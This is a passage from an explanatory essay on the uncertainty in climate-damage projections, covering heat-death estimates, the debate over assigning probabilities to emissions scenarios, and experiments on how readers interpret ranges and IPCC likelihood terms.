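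The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends that banks and governments use a pool of projections instead of a single study. Pooling would have reduced the effect of the Uzbek error, but it would help less with a fault that many studies share, such as treating neighbouring regions as independent.

### How much does rising income reduce the deaths?

Projections of deaths have a different weakness. Many assume that people in 2050 will be as vulnerable to heat as people are now, or reduce the risk by a fixed percentage, as in the study of 854 European cities. Carleton and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, instead estimated adaptation by using death records from 40 countries to measure how the effect of temperature on deaths varies with a region's income and usual climate. The same hot day kills fewer people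 in regions that are richer or more used to heat.

The Climate Impact Lab, the group behind that research, applied it to 2050 in a new report, *Human Health* (Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone, 2026). The report uses a scenario that the designers of the 2026 climate scenarios would probably not call extreme. In this scenario, the world has warmed by about 2.1°C in 2050 and is on course for about 3°C by 2100, with population and economic growth from SSP2.

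Warming would cause a net 10.7 additional deaths a year per 100,000 people if incomes did not grow, and 1.4 if they grew as SSP2 assumes. If that growth occurs, a projection that ignored it would overstate the additional deaths more than sevenfold.

The report describes this as "seven times more temperature-related deaths", which is misleading because the ratio compares only the net deaths added by climate change. Heat and cold would kill many other people in either case. The ratio is also large partly because the lower figure, 1.4 deaths per 100,000, is so close to zero. The difference of about 9 deaths per 100,000 is more informative.

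The Lab's global numbers are hard to reconcile. Grover-Kopec and colleagues estimate about 391,000 additional deaths a year in lower-income countries and 39,000 in higher-income ones, and Climate Impact Lab's *Energy* also gives a total of about 430,000. In a world of some nine billion people, that would be nearly 5 deaths per 100,000. The rate of 1.4 per 100,000 would mean only about 130,000 deaths. The two figures may come from different ways of averaging, and anyone who quotes one should know about the other.

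A small global average also hides large increases in hot, poor countries. Even with income growth, the projected rate rises by 68 per 100,000 in Niger, 60 in Burkina Faso and 51 in Pakistan, while it falls by more than 70 in parts of Scandinavia. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but the rate rises by 55 in Djibouti and by 25 in Kuwait, which is much wealthier. The Lab estimates that the worst-affected countries have a less than 10% chance of avoiding a net increase and a 10 to 25% chance of an increase twice as large as projected.

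The decrease in Scandinavia is much larger than the 4.9 per 100,000 that the 854-city study found for northern Europe. That study assumed much more warming, a later date and no adaptation, and it covered only cities, so the comparison is rough. But the gap suggests researchers still disagree widely about how many lives milder winters save. If the Lab overestimates this benefit, its net figure for the world is too low.

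Income growth, like emissions, is an assumption. If Niger stays poor, the estimate without growth would be closer to the truth. Kotz and colleagues find that poor regions lose the most from warming. If they are right, warming would reduce the income that people need to protect themselves, a loss that the standard scenarios leave out. Grover-Kopec and colleagues write that their research "explicitly does not attempt to forecast the future", but also that Faisalabad in Pakistan "will lose an additional 9,400 lives".

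### What adaptation costs

Counting the lives that air conditioning saves but not what it costs would understate the harm. Families pay for the machines and the electricity, and some give up work or time outdoors on hot days. Nobody has a complete record of what families spend and give up, so Carleton and colleagues inferred it from how people behave.

Grover-Kopec and colleagues note that a hot day does less harm in Houston than in Seattle, although both cities are wealthy. People in Seattle could protect themselves as well as people in Houston do, but they don't, presumably because the extra protection costs more than it is worth in a city with few hot days. In Houston it must be worth at least what it costs. As Seattle warms, its residents will buy more protection when the benefit reaches the cost, so economists can estimate the cost from the benefit at that point.

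With this method, Carleton and colleagues valued the deaths and the adaptation costs together at about 3.2% of global output in 2100 under high emissions. The figure depends on that scenario and on the value they placed on a life.

The inference is less reliable for poor households. A family in Djibouti may go without air conditioning because it has no savings or no reliable electricity, even if the protection would be worth far more than it costs. The Climate Impact Lab acknowledges that access to energy largely determines how many of the projected deaths people can avoid, and that many of the worst-affected regions lack it.

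### Why the harm could be higher than projected

Most projections of damage leave out part of the harm. According to The Regulatory Review, one common method omits deaths and sea level rise, and another omits deaths from wildfire smoke and any effect on economic growth. EDHEC Climate Institute says economists also generally exclude tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, even though these could make the damage much larger.

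Economic models can also underestimate damage by simplifying the weather. Many treat warming as the same everywhere and steady from year to year. Estrada, Tol and Botzen (2025), in *Economic consequences of spatial variation and temporal variability of climate change*, found that this underestimates losses by 17 to 45% under high emissions. In *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature*, including variability and extremes also raised estimated losses, but by a modest amount of nearly two percentage points.

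The *social cost of carbon* is the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. According to Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, an October 2026 review by three international research organisations concludes that earlier estimates were much too low and that the true figure could be up to four times as high. Four times is the top of the range, so it isn't the best estimate.

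A more basic objection is that researchers estimate future damage from past weather. The lead author of a British report told Common Dreams in February 2026 that current models "assume the future will behave like the past". Every exposure-response function relies on this assumption, but that alone doesn't show that projections are too low. People may cope with unfamiliar heat worse than projected, or adapt in ways not seen in past data.

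Sparse data make the problem worse in poor countries. Carleton and colleagues had to extend their results from 40 countries, most of them rich or middle-income, to the rest of the world. The largest projected increases in deaths are in places such as Niger, so they depend heavily on this extrapolation. The toll there could be higher than projected if hospitals and electricity grids fail in extreme heat, or lower if people have ways of coping that don't depend on income. Adding data from such countries could introduce errors, because researchers may have to combine unreliable sources, as they did for Uzbekistan.

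In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) went further, calling the possibility of climate change causing societal collapse or even human extinction "dangerously underexplored". They wanted researchers to study how warming could lead to mass deaths and how one crisis might set off others. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie argued that climate research already relied too much on extreme scenarios. In their reply, Kemp and colleagues maintained that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

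Both sides have a point because high emissions don't necessarily lead to catastrophe. Thousands of researchers used RCP8.5, but a typical study of crop yields under that scenario doesn't examine whether a failed harvest would lead to famine and war. Kemp and colleagues are right that such chains of events deserve more research, but the lack of research isn't evidence of how likely they are. For example, a 2% chance of losing 80% of the world's output would add 1.6 percentage points to the expected loss while leaving the central estimate almost unchanged. Readers who see only the central estimate would miss that risk. Treating the catastrophe as the expected outcome would overstate the expected loss from it by a factor of 50.

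### What would show a bias?

One retraction can't show that economists generally overstate the damage from warming. Critics look hardest at surprising results, such as the 62% estimate. If the Uzbek data had pushed the estimate down to a more ordinary figure, perhaps nobody would have checked them. A fairer test would be to recheck the data and methods behind a random sample of published estimates. If most of the corrected estimates were lower than the originals, that would be good evidence of exaggeration.

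A simpler check is to leave out one country at a time and see whether the result holds. The original paper's result doesn't hold when one small country is left out. This makes the result unreliable but not necessarily too high, because another country could have the opposite influence.

For deaths, the most useful evidence would be new records from hot, poor countries that were not among the original 40. Researchers could compare the deaths on hot days with the number that the Lab's method gives for a place with that income and climate. A consistent difference would show whether the projections are too high or too low. Researchers could also use these records to check whether the risk falls as countries get richer, since the drop from 10.7 to 1.4 depends on it.

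The effect of omitted harms is harder to test, because adding a harm to a damage estimate always raises the total. Researchers would also have to look for omitted benefits, such as longer growing seasons in cold countries, and subtract any damage the estimate already includes. If the total still rose, the original estimate was too low.

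## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

Many readers most want to know how likely the harm is, but a projection can leave this out even if its scenario and damage calculation are sound. To estimate it, someone has to judge how likely the scenario is. Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether anyone should make that judgment, and if so, who. Experts can give useful rough probabilities for ranges of emissions, but probabilities for detailed storylines about the future are much less trustworthy. Many decisions don't need an exact probability.

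### The dispute of 2001

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, describes 40 scenarios that assume no new climate policy. It states that none is the "most likely" or "best-guess" scenario, and it assigns no probabilities.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 to leaving scenarios without probabilities. Governments have to weigh the risk of dangerous warming against the cost of preventing it, which they can't do without some idea of how likely it is. He argued that if the experts declined to estimate the likelihood, the people using the scenarios would do it themselves and do it worse. A year later he compared scenarios without probabilities to a warning that a meteorite could destroy the Earth, which is useless to policymakers unless they also hear how probable it is.

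Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped create the scenarios, replied that societies differ fundamentally from the systems that natural scientists study. Physicists can repeat an experiment and count the outcomes, but nobody can rerun the 21st century, and its emissions depend on what people choose to do. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) reports a second objection from the same side, that experts who assign probabilities to something they know almost nothing about hide their ignorance instead of measuring it.

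The IPCC's publications differed on this question. *Building Experience with Subjective Methods*, from the IPCC's 2001 assessment, defends expert judgment on the grounds that "science for policy" differs from science itself, and that policymakers need the best judgment available when they decide. The 2007 *Fourth Assessment Report* simply set out both positions and called the matter one of "considerable debate".

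### Do users supply their own probabilities?

Schneider's prediction came true within the year. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper wanted a probability range for future warming, and since the scenarios had no probabilities, they treated all of them as equally likely. This was an easy assumption to make because the IPCC's summary had called the scenarios "equally valid".

The probabilities produced by equal weighting depend on how the scenarios are grouped, so the method is not neutral. The 40 scenarios belong to four families, called A1, A2, B1 and B2. The IPCC also divided them into six groups, three of which are in the A1 family. Weighting the four families equally puts the chance of an A1 world at 25%, while weighting the six groups equally puts it at 50%, even though both calculations use the same information about the future.

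The history of RCP8.5 is stronger evidence for Schneider's argument. Its creators never called it likely, but thousands of researchers still used it as "business as usual".

Experts don't think the scenarios are equally likely. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) divided possible carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 into six ranges. For each of the 15 pairs of ranges, they asked specialists, most of whom worked on the SSPs, which range was more likely and by how much. They then calculated each specialist's probabilities from the answers. People find such comparisons easier than stating probabilities directly, and the method ensures that the probabilities add up to 100%.

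Ho and colleagues collected experts' estimates in three studies in 2016 and 2017. In the largest, with 38 usable responses, the typical expert's central estimate was about 54 billion tonnes a year, assuming mild climate policy at best. Across all three, only 3 of 66 experts gave a central estimate within the range of SSP5, the fossil-fuelled world, and none gave a higher one. If researchers had printed that result next to RCP8.5 at the time, few readers could have taken that scenario for the expected future.

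The experts disagreed widely, though. The middle half of the central estimates in the largest study spanned 37 billion tonnes, and three people's answers across the studies implied emissions below zero. The participants also expected little agreement with their colleagues. Some of those invited refused to take part because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities. The experts who did answer may have overlooked the same possibilities, since most had learned about the future from the same models.

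### Can human choices have probabilities?

Nobody can derive the chance of high emissions by counting past cases, as Grübler and Nakićenović argued, but the same is true of much else in climate projections. Schneider replied in 2002 that scientists also have to estimate probabilities for physical systems they can't measure. Climate researchers give ranges for warming even though nobody has observed how the planet responds to the carbon dioxide concentrations of 2100. People also often assign probabilities to other people's choices, for example when they bet on an election or lend money.

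The argument against giving scenarios probabilities is much stronger when the person asking for them also chooses which scenario to pursue. A government that is deciding whether to cut emissions has little use for the probability that it will do so. If a large country's ministers hear that high emissions have only a 5% chance, they may do less to cut emissions, which would make the estimate too low.

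A council in New Zealand can't noticeably change the world's emissions. To decide how high to build a sea wall, it needs to know how likely high emissions are, even though other people's decisions will determine them. Probabilities are therefore more useful for adapting to climate change than for deciding how much of it to prevent.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith objected that a few detailed storylines make people overconfident. As a story gains detail, it seems more likely, and people find it harder to imagine other routes to the same emissions.

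The argument draws on a well-known experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. They described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer was the choice of 85%. It can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

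P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is never greater than 1, so adding B can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake at a conference in 1982. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely it was that American oil consumption would fall by 30% in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that oil prices would rise dramatically and consumption would fall by 30%. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for both events. In another pair of questions, the mean estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations was 0.14%, but it was 0.47% when the question added a Soviet invasion of Poland. The extra event gave the forecasters a reason for the outcome, so they wrongly judged both events together to be more likely than the outcome alone.

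The High scenario of 2026 combines a rollback of climate policy, resurgent nationalism and slow progress in clean energy. If, for illustration, each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Many readers would still find the full story more convincing than any one of its parts, because nationalism helps to explain the rollback.

But the probability of a scenario's storyline differs from the probability of its emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that many different scenarios could produce similar emissions, and they call their own storylines "illustrative". The world could emit as much as in the High scenario without a surge of nationalism, perhaps because cheap energy led to enormous demand. A reader who judges the story may overrate its probability because it is vivid, and may also overlook other ways the same warming could happen.

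Asking for a number doesn't solve this problem, since Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters all gave numbers. It's better to ask about ranges of outcomes without a story attached. Ho and colleagues asked their experts about ranges of emissions and specified only the level of climate policy to assume.

### How researchers calculate probabilities for emissions

Researchers who want a full probability distribution usually start with the causes of emissions, such as population growth and the cost of clean energy, and give each a range of likely values. A computer picks one value for each cause at random, calculates the resulting emissions, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If emissions exceed some level in 5% of the runs, the researchers put the chance of exceeding it at 5%.

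Forest, Webster and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty Analysis of Global Climate Change Projections*, varied eight causes of emissions and three properties of the climate. They used the 20th-century climate record to narrow the ranges for the climate properties, but relied on expert judgment for the causes of emissions. Without climate policy, they projected a mean warming of 2.5°C between 1990 and 2100, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.3°C. With a stringent policy, the mean was 1.6°C and the interval 0.7 to 3.2°C. They reported the two policy cases separately and did not assign a probability to either.

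The method can go wrong when causes depend on each other. Countries that get richer usually have fewer children, but picking each value separately will often combine very fast economic growth with very fast population growth. Ho and colleagues suspect that this widened the ranges in Gillingham and others' comparison of six models, which assumed that economic and population growth were unrelated. The six models' central estimates for 2100 were typically about 87 billion tonnes a year, compared with the experts' 58 billion.

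More recently, Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery (2021) extrapolated each country's population, income and carbon intensity from past trends. Kevin Rennert and colleagues (2022) combined statistical projections with surveys of experts, whom they also asked about future climate policy. Both approaches still require someone to judge how far the future will resemble the past.

In 2008, van Vuuren and colleagues compromised by giving probabilities to the causes of emissions within each of the four families of scenarios from 2000, but not to the families themselves. For example, it's easier to predict how fast the world economy will grow if one assumes that globalisation continues rapidly. They ran their energy model 750 times with values that fitted each storyline. Without climate policy, total emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 2,900 to 9,200 billion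 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The compromise keeps the inputs consistent and shows which of them matter most, but users still have to decide which storyline to believe. The range is also wide enough to include totals comparable with SSP5-8.5, so calculating probabilities in 2008 wouldn't have removed the effect of the assumptions about fossil fuels that researchers shared at the time.

### Is "plausible" a probability without a number?

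The designers of the 2026 scenarios call the newer projections valuable but still decline to give probabilities, because the calculations need "methodological choices and subjective judgments that are not widely shared across the community". They leave it to other researchers to assess how likely their scenarios are.

This is a reasonable position for a group that needs dozens of modelling teams to agree on a common set of scenarios. But by calling every scenario plausible, meaning that its likelihood is "non-negligible", the group has already judged that each one's likelihood exceeds some minimum. Its reasons for calling the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible, such as the falling cost of renewable energy, are the same reasons a forecaster would give for lowering that scenario's probability.

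For the low scenarios, the designers also considered how fast countries could physically and economically cut emissions or remove carbon dioxide from the air. This is a judgment about feasibility rather than probability, since a very rapid cut might be feasible but still unlikely.

Calling the high scenarios "plausible" implies that their probability is above some minimum, and whether they qualify depends on what that minimum is. In the probabilistic projections of 2024, the chance of exceeding the emissions of SSP5-8.5 is well below 1%, and the chance of exceeding those of SSP3-7.0 is below 5%. Both scenarios are implausible if "non-negligible" means at least 5%, but SSP3-7.0 might be plausible if it means at least 1%. An engineer who designs flood defences for a one-in-a-hundred-year flood wouldn't call a 1% chance negligible, while someone buying a house might. The scenarios' designers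 could have stated their minimum without giving each scenario its own probability.

They also judge the scenarios plausible "conditional on the assumption of no climate change impacts", an assumption they know to be false. They have therefore judged P(High given no impacts), but readers want to know P(High). Climate damage could lower emissions by shrinking the world economy, or raise them if governments abandoned climate policy to deal with repeated emergencies. Researchers who use the scenarios to calculate the damage could put it back into the models that produced the emissions and check whether High is still possible.

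### Decisions that don't need agreed probabilities

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way to avoid the dispute. Nakicenovic had been on the side that opposed probabilities in 2001. The paper describes climate change as a case of *deep uncertainty*, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. The usual approach is to estimate probabilities first and then choose the best policy. For deep uncertainty, the paper instead recommends starting with the possible policies and asking in which futures each would fail.

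An analyst uses a computer to create thousands of possible futures and tests a policy in all of them. The analyst then separates the futures in which the policy does well from those in which it does badly, finds out what the bad ones have in common, and can look for a cheap way to protect against them. The aim is a *robust* policy, which performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures even if it isn't the best in any of them.

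Suppose a council has to choose between three sea walls. All the costs are invented, in millions of dollars, and include flood damage.

| | If emissions turn out lower | If emissions turn out high |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 60 |
| High wall | 16 | 16 |
| Low wall that the council can raise later | 11 | 19 |

If only the first two walls were available, the high wall would have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of high emissions was above 12%. Councillors who put the chance at 5% would then favour a different wall from those who put it at 20%. The third wall has the lowest expected cost for any chance between about 2% and 62%, so both groups can agree on it. The council therefore needs only a very rough probability, and only at the end of the analysis. Watts's advice to New Zealand's councils to build in stages follows the same logic. Building in stages works only if a council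 notices the change early enough to raise the wall before a flood.

Lempert and colleagues still make some use of probabilities. In one of their examples, the best near-term strategy for cutting emissions depended mainly on how likely very large climate damage was and how variable the climate would be. They could show policymakers how high those probabilities would have to be to justify a different strategy. They also concede that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because the analyst chooses the models, the range of futures and the policies to test. A policy that looks robust may fail in a future that nobody included. Lempert and colleagues expect the usual approach to be more useful when people understand a problem well or have few ways to hedge.

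Schneider's own testimony to the US Senate, *The Case for Climate Change Action* (2003), includes a useful estimate of risk that doesn't depend on scenario probabilities. He compared a fossil-heavy scenario with a high-technology one, combining each with low, middle and high estimates of *climate sensitivity*, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The high estimate, 6.8°C, had a 10% chance of being exceeded, and it took both scenarios past 3.5°C of warming at around 2040. The chance of passing 3.5°C was therefore at least 10% however one weighted the two scenarios. The 6.8°C estimate came from a single study, and the IPCC's range at the time ended at 4.5°C. Schneider expected full probability distributions to be "the wave of the future" but warned that individual answers would remain controversial and dependent on their assumptions "for a considerable time to come".

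### Storylines and rough orderings

Lempert's method is meant for people making a decision, such as which sea wall to build, so it is of little help to someone reading about heat deaths in a newspaper, who mainly wants to know how to interpret the number.

In 2018, Ted Shepherd and colleagues recommended *storylines*, meaning physically consistent sequences of events, such as the August 2003 heatwave returning in a warmer Europe. These differ from the social stories that Morgan and Keith criticised. The researcher assigns no probability to the sequence, but studies what caused it and how much worse warming would make it. People can picture such an event and check whether their hospitals would cope.

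The vividness that makes a storyline useful for planning can also make it seem too likely, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

Rough orderings are more useful for general readers. The designers of the 2026 scenarios expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. Even this rough ordering limits how likely the highest scenario, High, can be. Suppose each of the seven scenarios represents a separate band of emissions, and High is less likely than each of the five between the extremes. Then High can't have a chance of more than one in six, because the chances of those six bands would otherwise add up to more than 100%. Its chance could still be far lower. In the invented country with 100,000 heat deaths under high emissions, that limit would put the chance of more than 60,000 deaths at no more than about 17%, compared with 95% for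 a reader who assumed high emissions were certain.

An ordering like this requires less agreement among experts than exact probabilities do. Two experts who put the chance of High at 2% and 10% can both accept it. They would still have to agree on which emissions count as High, because a wider range of emissions is always at least as likely as a narrower range within it.

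## What do readers understand when they are given ranges and conditions?

Printing the scenario, the range and a rough probability next to a projection of harm helps only if readers understand them. In psychology experiments, readers lose little trust in a number when they see its range, and they understand words such as "likely" better when percentages appear beside them. But these experiments provide almost no evidence on whether readers keep in mind a condition such as "under high emissions".

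### A range in numbers or a warning in words

Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

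In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the estimate with a warning that there was "some uncertainty" around it and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the warning. The drop for the range was small enough that it could be due to chance.

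The table combines the four online experiments. Each figure is the difference from people who saw only the estimate, divided by the typical spread of individual answers (the standard deviation).

| | Range in numbers | Warning in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If trust follows a bell curve, about 71% of the people who saw only the estimate trusted the number more than the average person who read the warning did. For the average person who saw the range, the figure is 56%, where 50% would mean no difference.

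People who read the warning learned only that the estimate might be off, while those who saw the range also learned by how much, so this isn't purely a comparison of numbers with words. A more informative sentence might have done less damage.

The format of a range also affects how much readers trust the number. In the third experiment, people read a news article about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Trust in the number didn't fall measurably when the article added "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the estimate, but it did fall when the article gave the range alone. Several stories about heat and inactivity printed "470,000 to 700,000" deaths without a central estimate, but those two numbers come from different scenarios, so the finding may not apply to them. The word "estimated" had no effect on how uncertain the number seemed, so a reporter who adds only that word probably conveys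 no uncertainty.

Readers paid little attention to the width of the range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it, readers judged the number to be about as uncertain as before. The researchers suggest that people lacked the context to judge the width. This is likely, because few readers know whether 71,000 is a large error in a count of unemployed people. Projections of harm have the same problem. A reader who sees an interval of −6.6 to 35.5 deaths per 100,000 may not notice that it includes a decrease unless the writer points this out.

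The fourth experiment used migration figures and a national sample of British adults to test whether people use a range as an excuse to dismiss a number they dislike. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less in every version, but adding a range or a warning affected them no differently from other readers.

On the BBC website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure was slightly more uncertain than did readers who saw only 3.9%, but the two groups didn't differ measurably in their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to answer a survey and already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7, so they may have been less likely than the general public to lose trust.

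All five experiments concerned the present or the past. Statisticians could in principle count every unemployed person, whereas nobody can yet count the deaths in 2050. The results may also apply to projections, but the experiments didn't test that.

Earlier evidence was more mixed. Van der Bles and colleagues describe research by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which giving a range made a government agency seem honest and competent to some people, and dishonest and incompetent to others. Some people thought the agency more honest for giving a range but still doubted its competence. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), also concluded that the few existing studies showed no consistent harm and that the effect varies with the person and the format.

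The review separates *direct* uncertainty about a number, which a range can express, from *indirect* uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. Dependence on a scenario doesn't fit either category well, because the scenario is part of the question the researchers answered rather than a measure of how sure they are of the answer.

Trust is also an imperfect measure of good communication, because people should sometimes trust a number less. Readers of the retracted 2024 projection of income losses would have been right to doubt it more once they knew how uncertain it was.

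### How readers interpret "likely"

The IPCC often states probabilities in *calibrated* language, in which each term stands for a fixed range. In its 2007 report, "virtually certain" meant a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90% and "likely" above 66%. "About as likely as not" meant 33 to 66%, "unlikely" below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. Some terms overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

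People who haven't seen the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms have to guess what the terms mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that might have been intended. One group saw only the words, another could open the IPCC's definitions with a click, and the other two saw percentages printed beside each term, either the IPCC's own ranges or narrower ones.

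The table compares the median estimates of people who saw percentages in the sentence with those of people who did not.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median without percentages | Median with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without percentages, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Individual readers also differed widely. When volunteers read that recent temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere were "very likely" higher than in any other 50-year period of the past 500 years, a quarter of them took this to mean a probability below 70%.

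Access to the definitions helped only a little. Among people who could look them up, 13.5% of the ranges given for these four terms lay fully within the IPCC's limits, compared with 6.1% among people who saw only the words. Putting percentages in the sentence itself worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%.

Even with percentages in front of them, readers gave estimates outside the IPCC's limits about four times in ten. Some may have given their own opinion of the climate instead of the intended meaning. The scoring is also strict, because reading "likely" as 65% counts as wrong, just as reading it as 20% does.

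Some of the sentences were also hard to follow. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and three of these became double negatives. In one, it is "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" would have given a high number. The double negatives probably don't explain most of the misreading, since the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term.

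A sample from one campus, 60% of it students, can't represent the public. But later research in 24 countries and 17 languages found the same tendency to read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than intended, and putting percentages beside the words helped there too. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that the IPCC "may be dramatically undermining its own work" with this vocabulary. That criticism is fair for "very unlikely" but too harsh for "likely", which the median reader in Illinois understood almost exactly as intended.

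Budescu (2016) urged the IPCC to print a range with each term and to let its authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". The Illinois experiment supports this advice. Volunteers' own ranges for "very likely" were about 11 percentage points wide when they saw a narrow range and 23 points wide when they saw the IPCC's range. Unlike the people who read about unemployment, these readers responded to the width of the range, perhaps because everyone knows that a probability runs from 0 to 100%.

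### One vague forecast or two that disagree

A range may be wide because each expert is unsure, or because the experts disagree. Benjamin and Budescu (2018) compared these cases in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing*. They showed 130 students in New York forecasts of how far the sea would rise over 50 years at ports in southern California. Each student saw three pairs of forecasts from the same two unnamed scientists, and each pair spanned 10 to 40 inches.

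| | Both forecast 10–40 inches | One forecast 10, the other 40 | One forecast 10–25, the other 25–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best guess (inches) | 25.9 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Average width of the range students considered likely (inches) | 23.3 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| Confidence in the guess (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The students were most confident when the scientists agreed on a wide range and least confident when the scientists gave two different exact numbers. They also rated the conflicting forecasts less credible and offered more money to insure a bet on their own guess. In every case the students expected a narrower range than the scientists had given.

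The students' best guess was always close to the midpoint of the two forecasts. Even when one scientist forecast 10 inches and the other 40, they guessed about 25. Averaging is often sensible when two experts disagree about the same future, but much less so for the results of two scenarios, which describe different futures. The experiment doesn't show whether readers would recognise this difference.

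Benjamin and Budescu also varied the explanation for the uncertainty, telling some students that the scientists had used the same climate model and others that the scientists had used different models. They varied the number of starting conditions in the same way. Neither change had a measurable effect, though with only about 32 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest one. Still, the result is a reason to check whether readers notice when two numbers differ because of the scenario, instead of assuming that an explanation is enough.

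A larger study of 937 Americans, most of them from a national panel, confirmed that people prefer vague agreement to precise disagreement, though the difference in confidence was small (4.4 compared with 4.2). When each scientist gave a range, participants rated overlapping ranges much like agreement and separate ranges much like disagreement. The participants' own best guesses were 2 to 4 inches below the scientists' average, so this broader group discounted the forecasts more than the students had.

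Benjamin and Budescu conclude that overly precise forecasts make the public more likely to see disagreement and dismiss the information. Their example is a North Carolina report that projected a sea-level rise of 39 inches by 2100. Local groups who feared economic ruin campaigned against it, and the government then banned policies based on such projections. This is weak evidence about precision, because the report gave a range of 15 to 55 inches. Its opponents also had property to protect, so a wider range might not have changed their minds.

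### "When, not if"

In 2015, the psychologists Timothy Ballard and Stephan Lewandowsky tried moving the uncertainty from the size of a change to its date. They compared a conventional projection, that the temperature would rise by between 1.6 and 2.4°C by 2065, with a projection that it would rise by at least 2°C at some time between 2054 and 2083. Both describe the same expected warming, but people who read the second considered climate change more serious and were more supportive of government action.

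Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019), in *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?*, tried twice to reproduce the result and did not succeed. Ballard was also one of the researchers, so the failure is hard to blame on a hostile team. They had noticed that the original experiment presented the conventional projection with about 270 words of text and the alternative with 120. The shorter text could have made the alternative more appealing regardless of its format.

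The first replication used shorter texts and 513 American adults. The format had no significant effect on how certain people were that the change would happen or how much it concerned them. Only 36% passed all three attention checks, so inattention might have hidden an effect. But when the researchers compared 111 attentive participants, the differences were again not significant, and most were in the opposite direction to the original finding.

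In the second replication, 214 Americans read about five invented diseases. Some texts said that cases would rise by 2027 and that "the only question is by how much", while others gave a fixed rise and a range of dates. Average concern on a nine-point scale was 5.73 when the size of the rise was uncertain and 5.78 when the date was uncertain. These data were about 11 times as likely if the format has no effect on concern as if it has one.

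Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues recommend treating the two formats as equivalent and letting communicators use whichever suits them. Results by warming level resemble the alternative format because they fix the temperature and leave the date open. Presenting results this way probably won't alarm readers more, though neither replication tested projections of deaths at a given temperature.

A "when, not if" statement can also be false. Under the Very Low scenario of 2026, warming peaks below 2°C, so whether the world reaches 2°C depends on emissions. The projections in the first replication began with "Scientists project that" and named no scenario, so even the conventional version gave a range without stating a condition.

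### Admitting what nobody can know

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested how much uncertainty scientists can admit before people stop accepting their predictions. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults about sea-level rise over the next 100 years.

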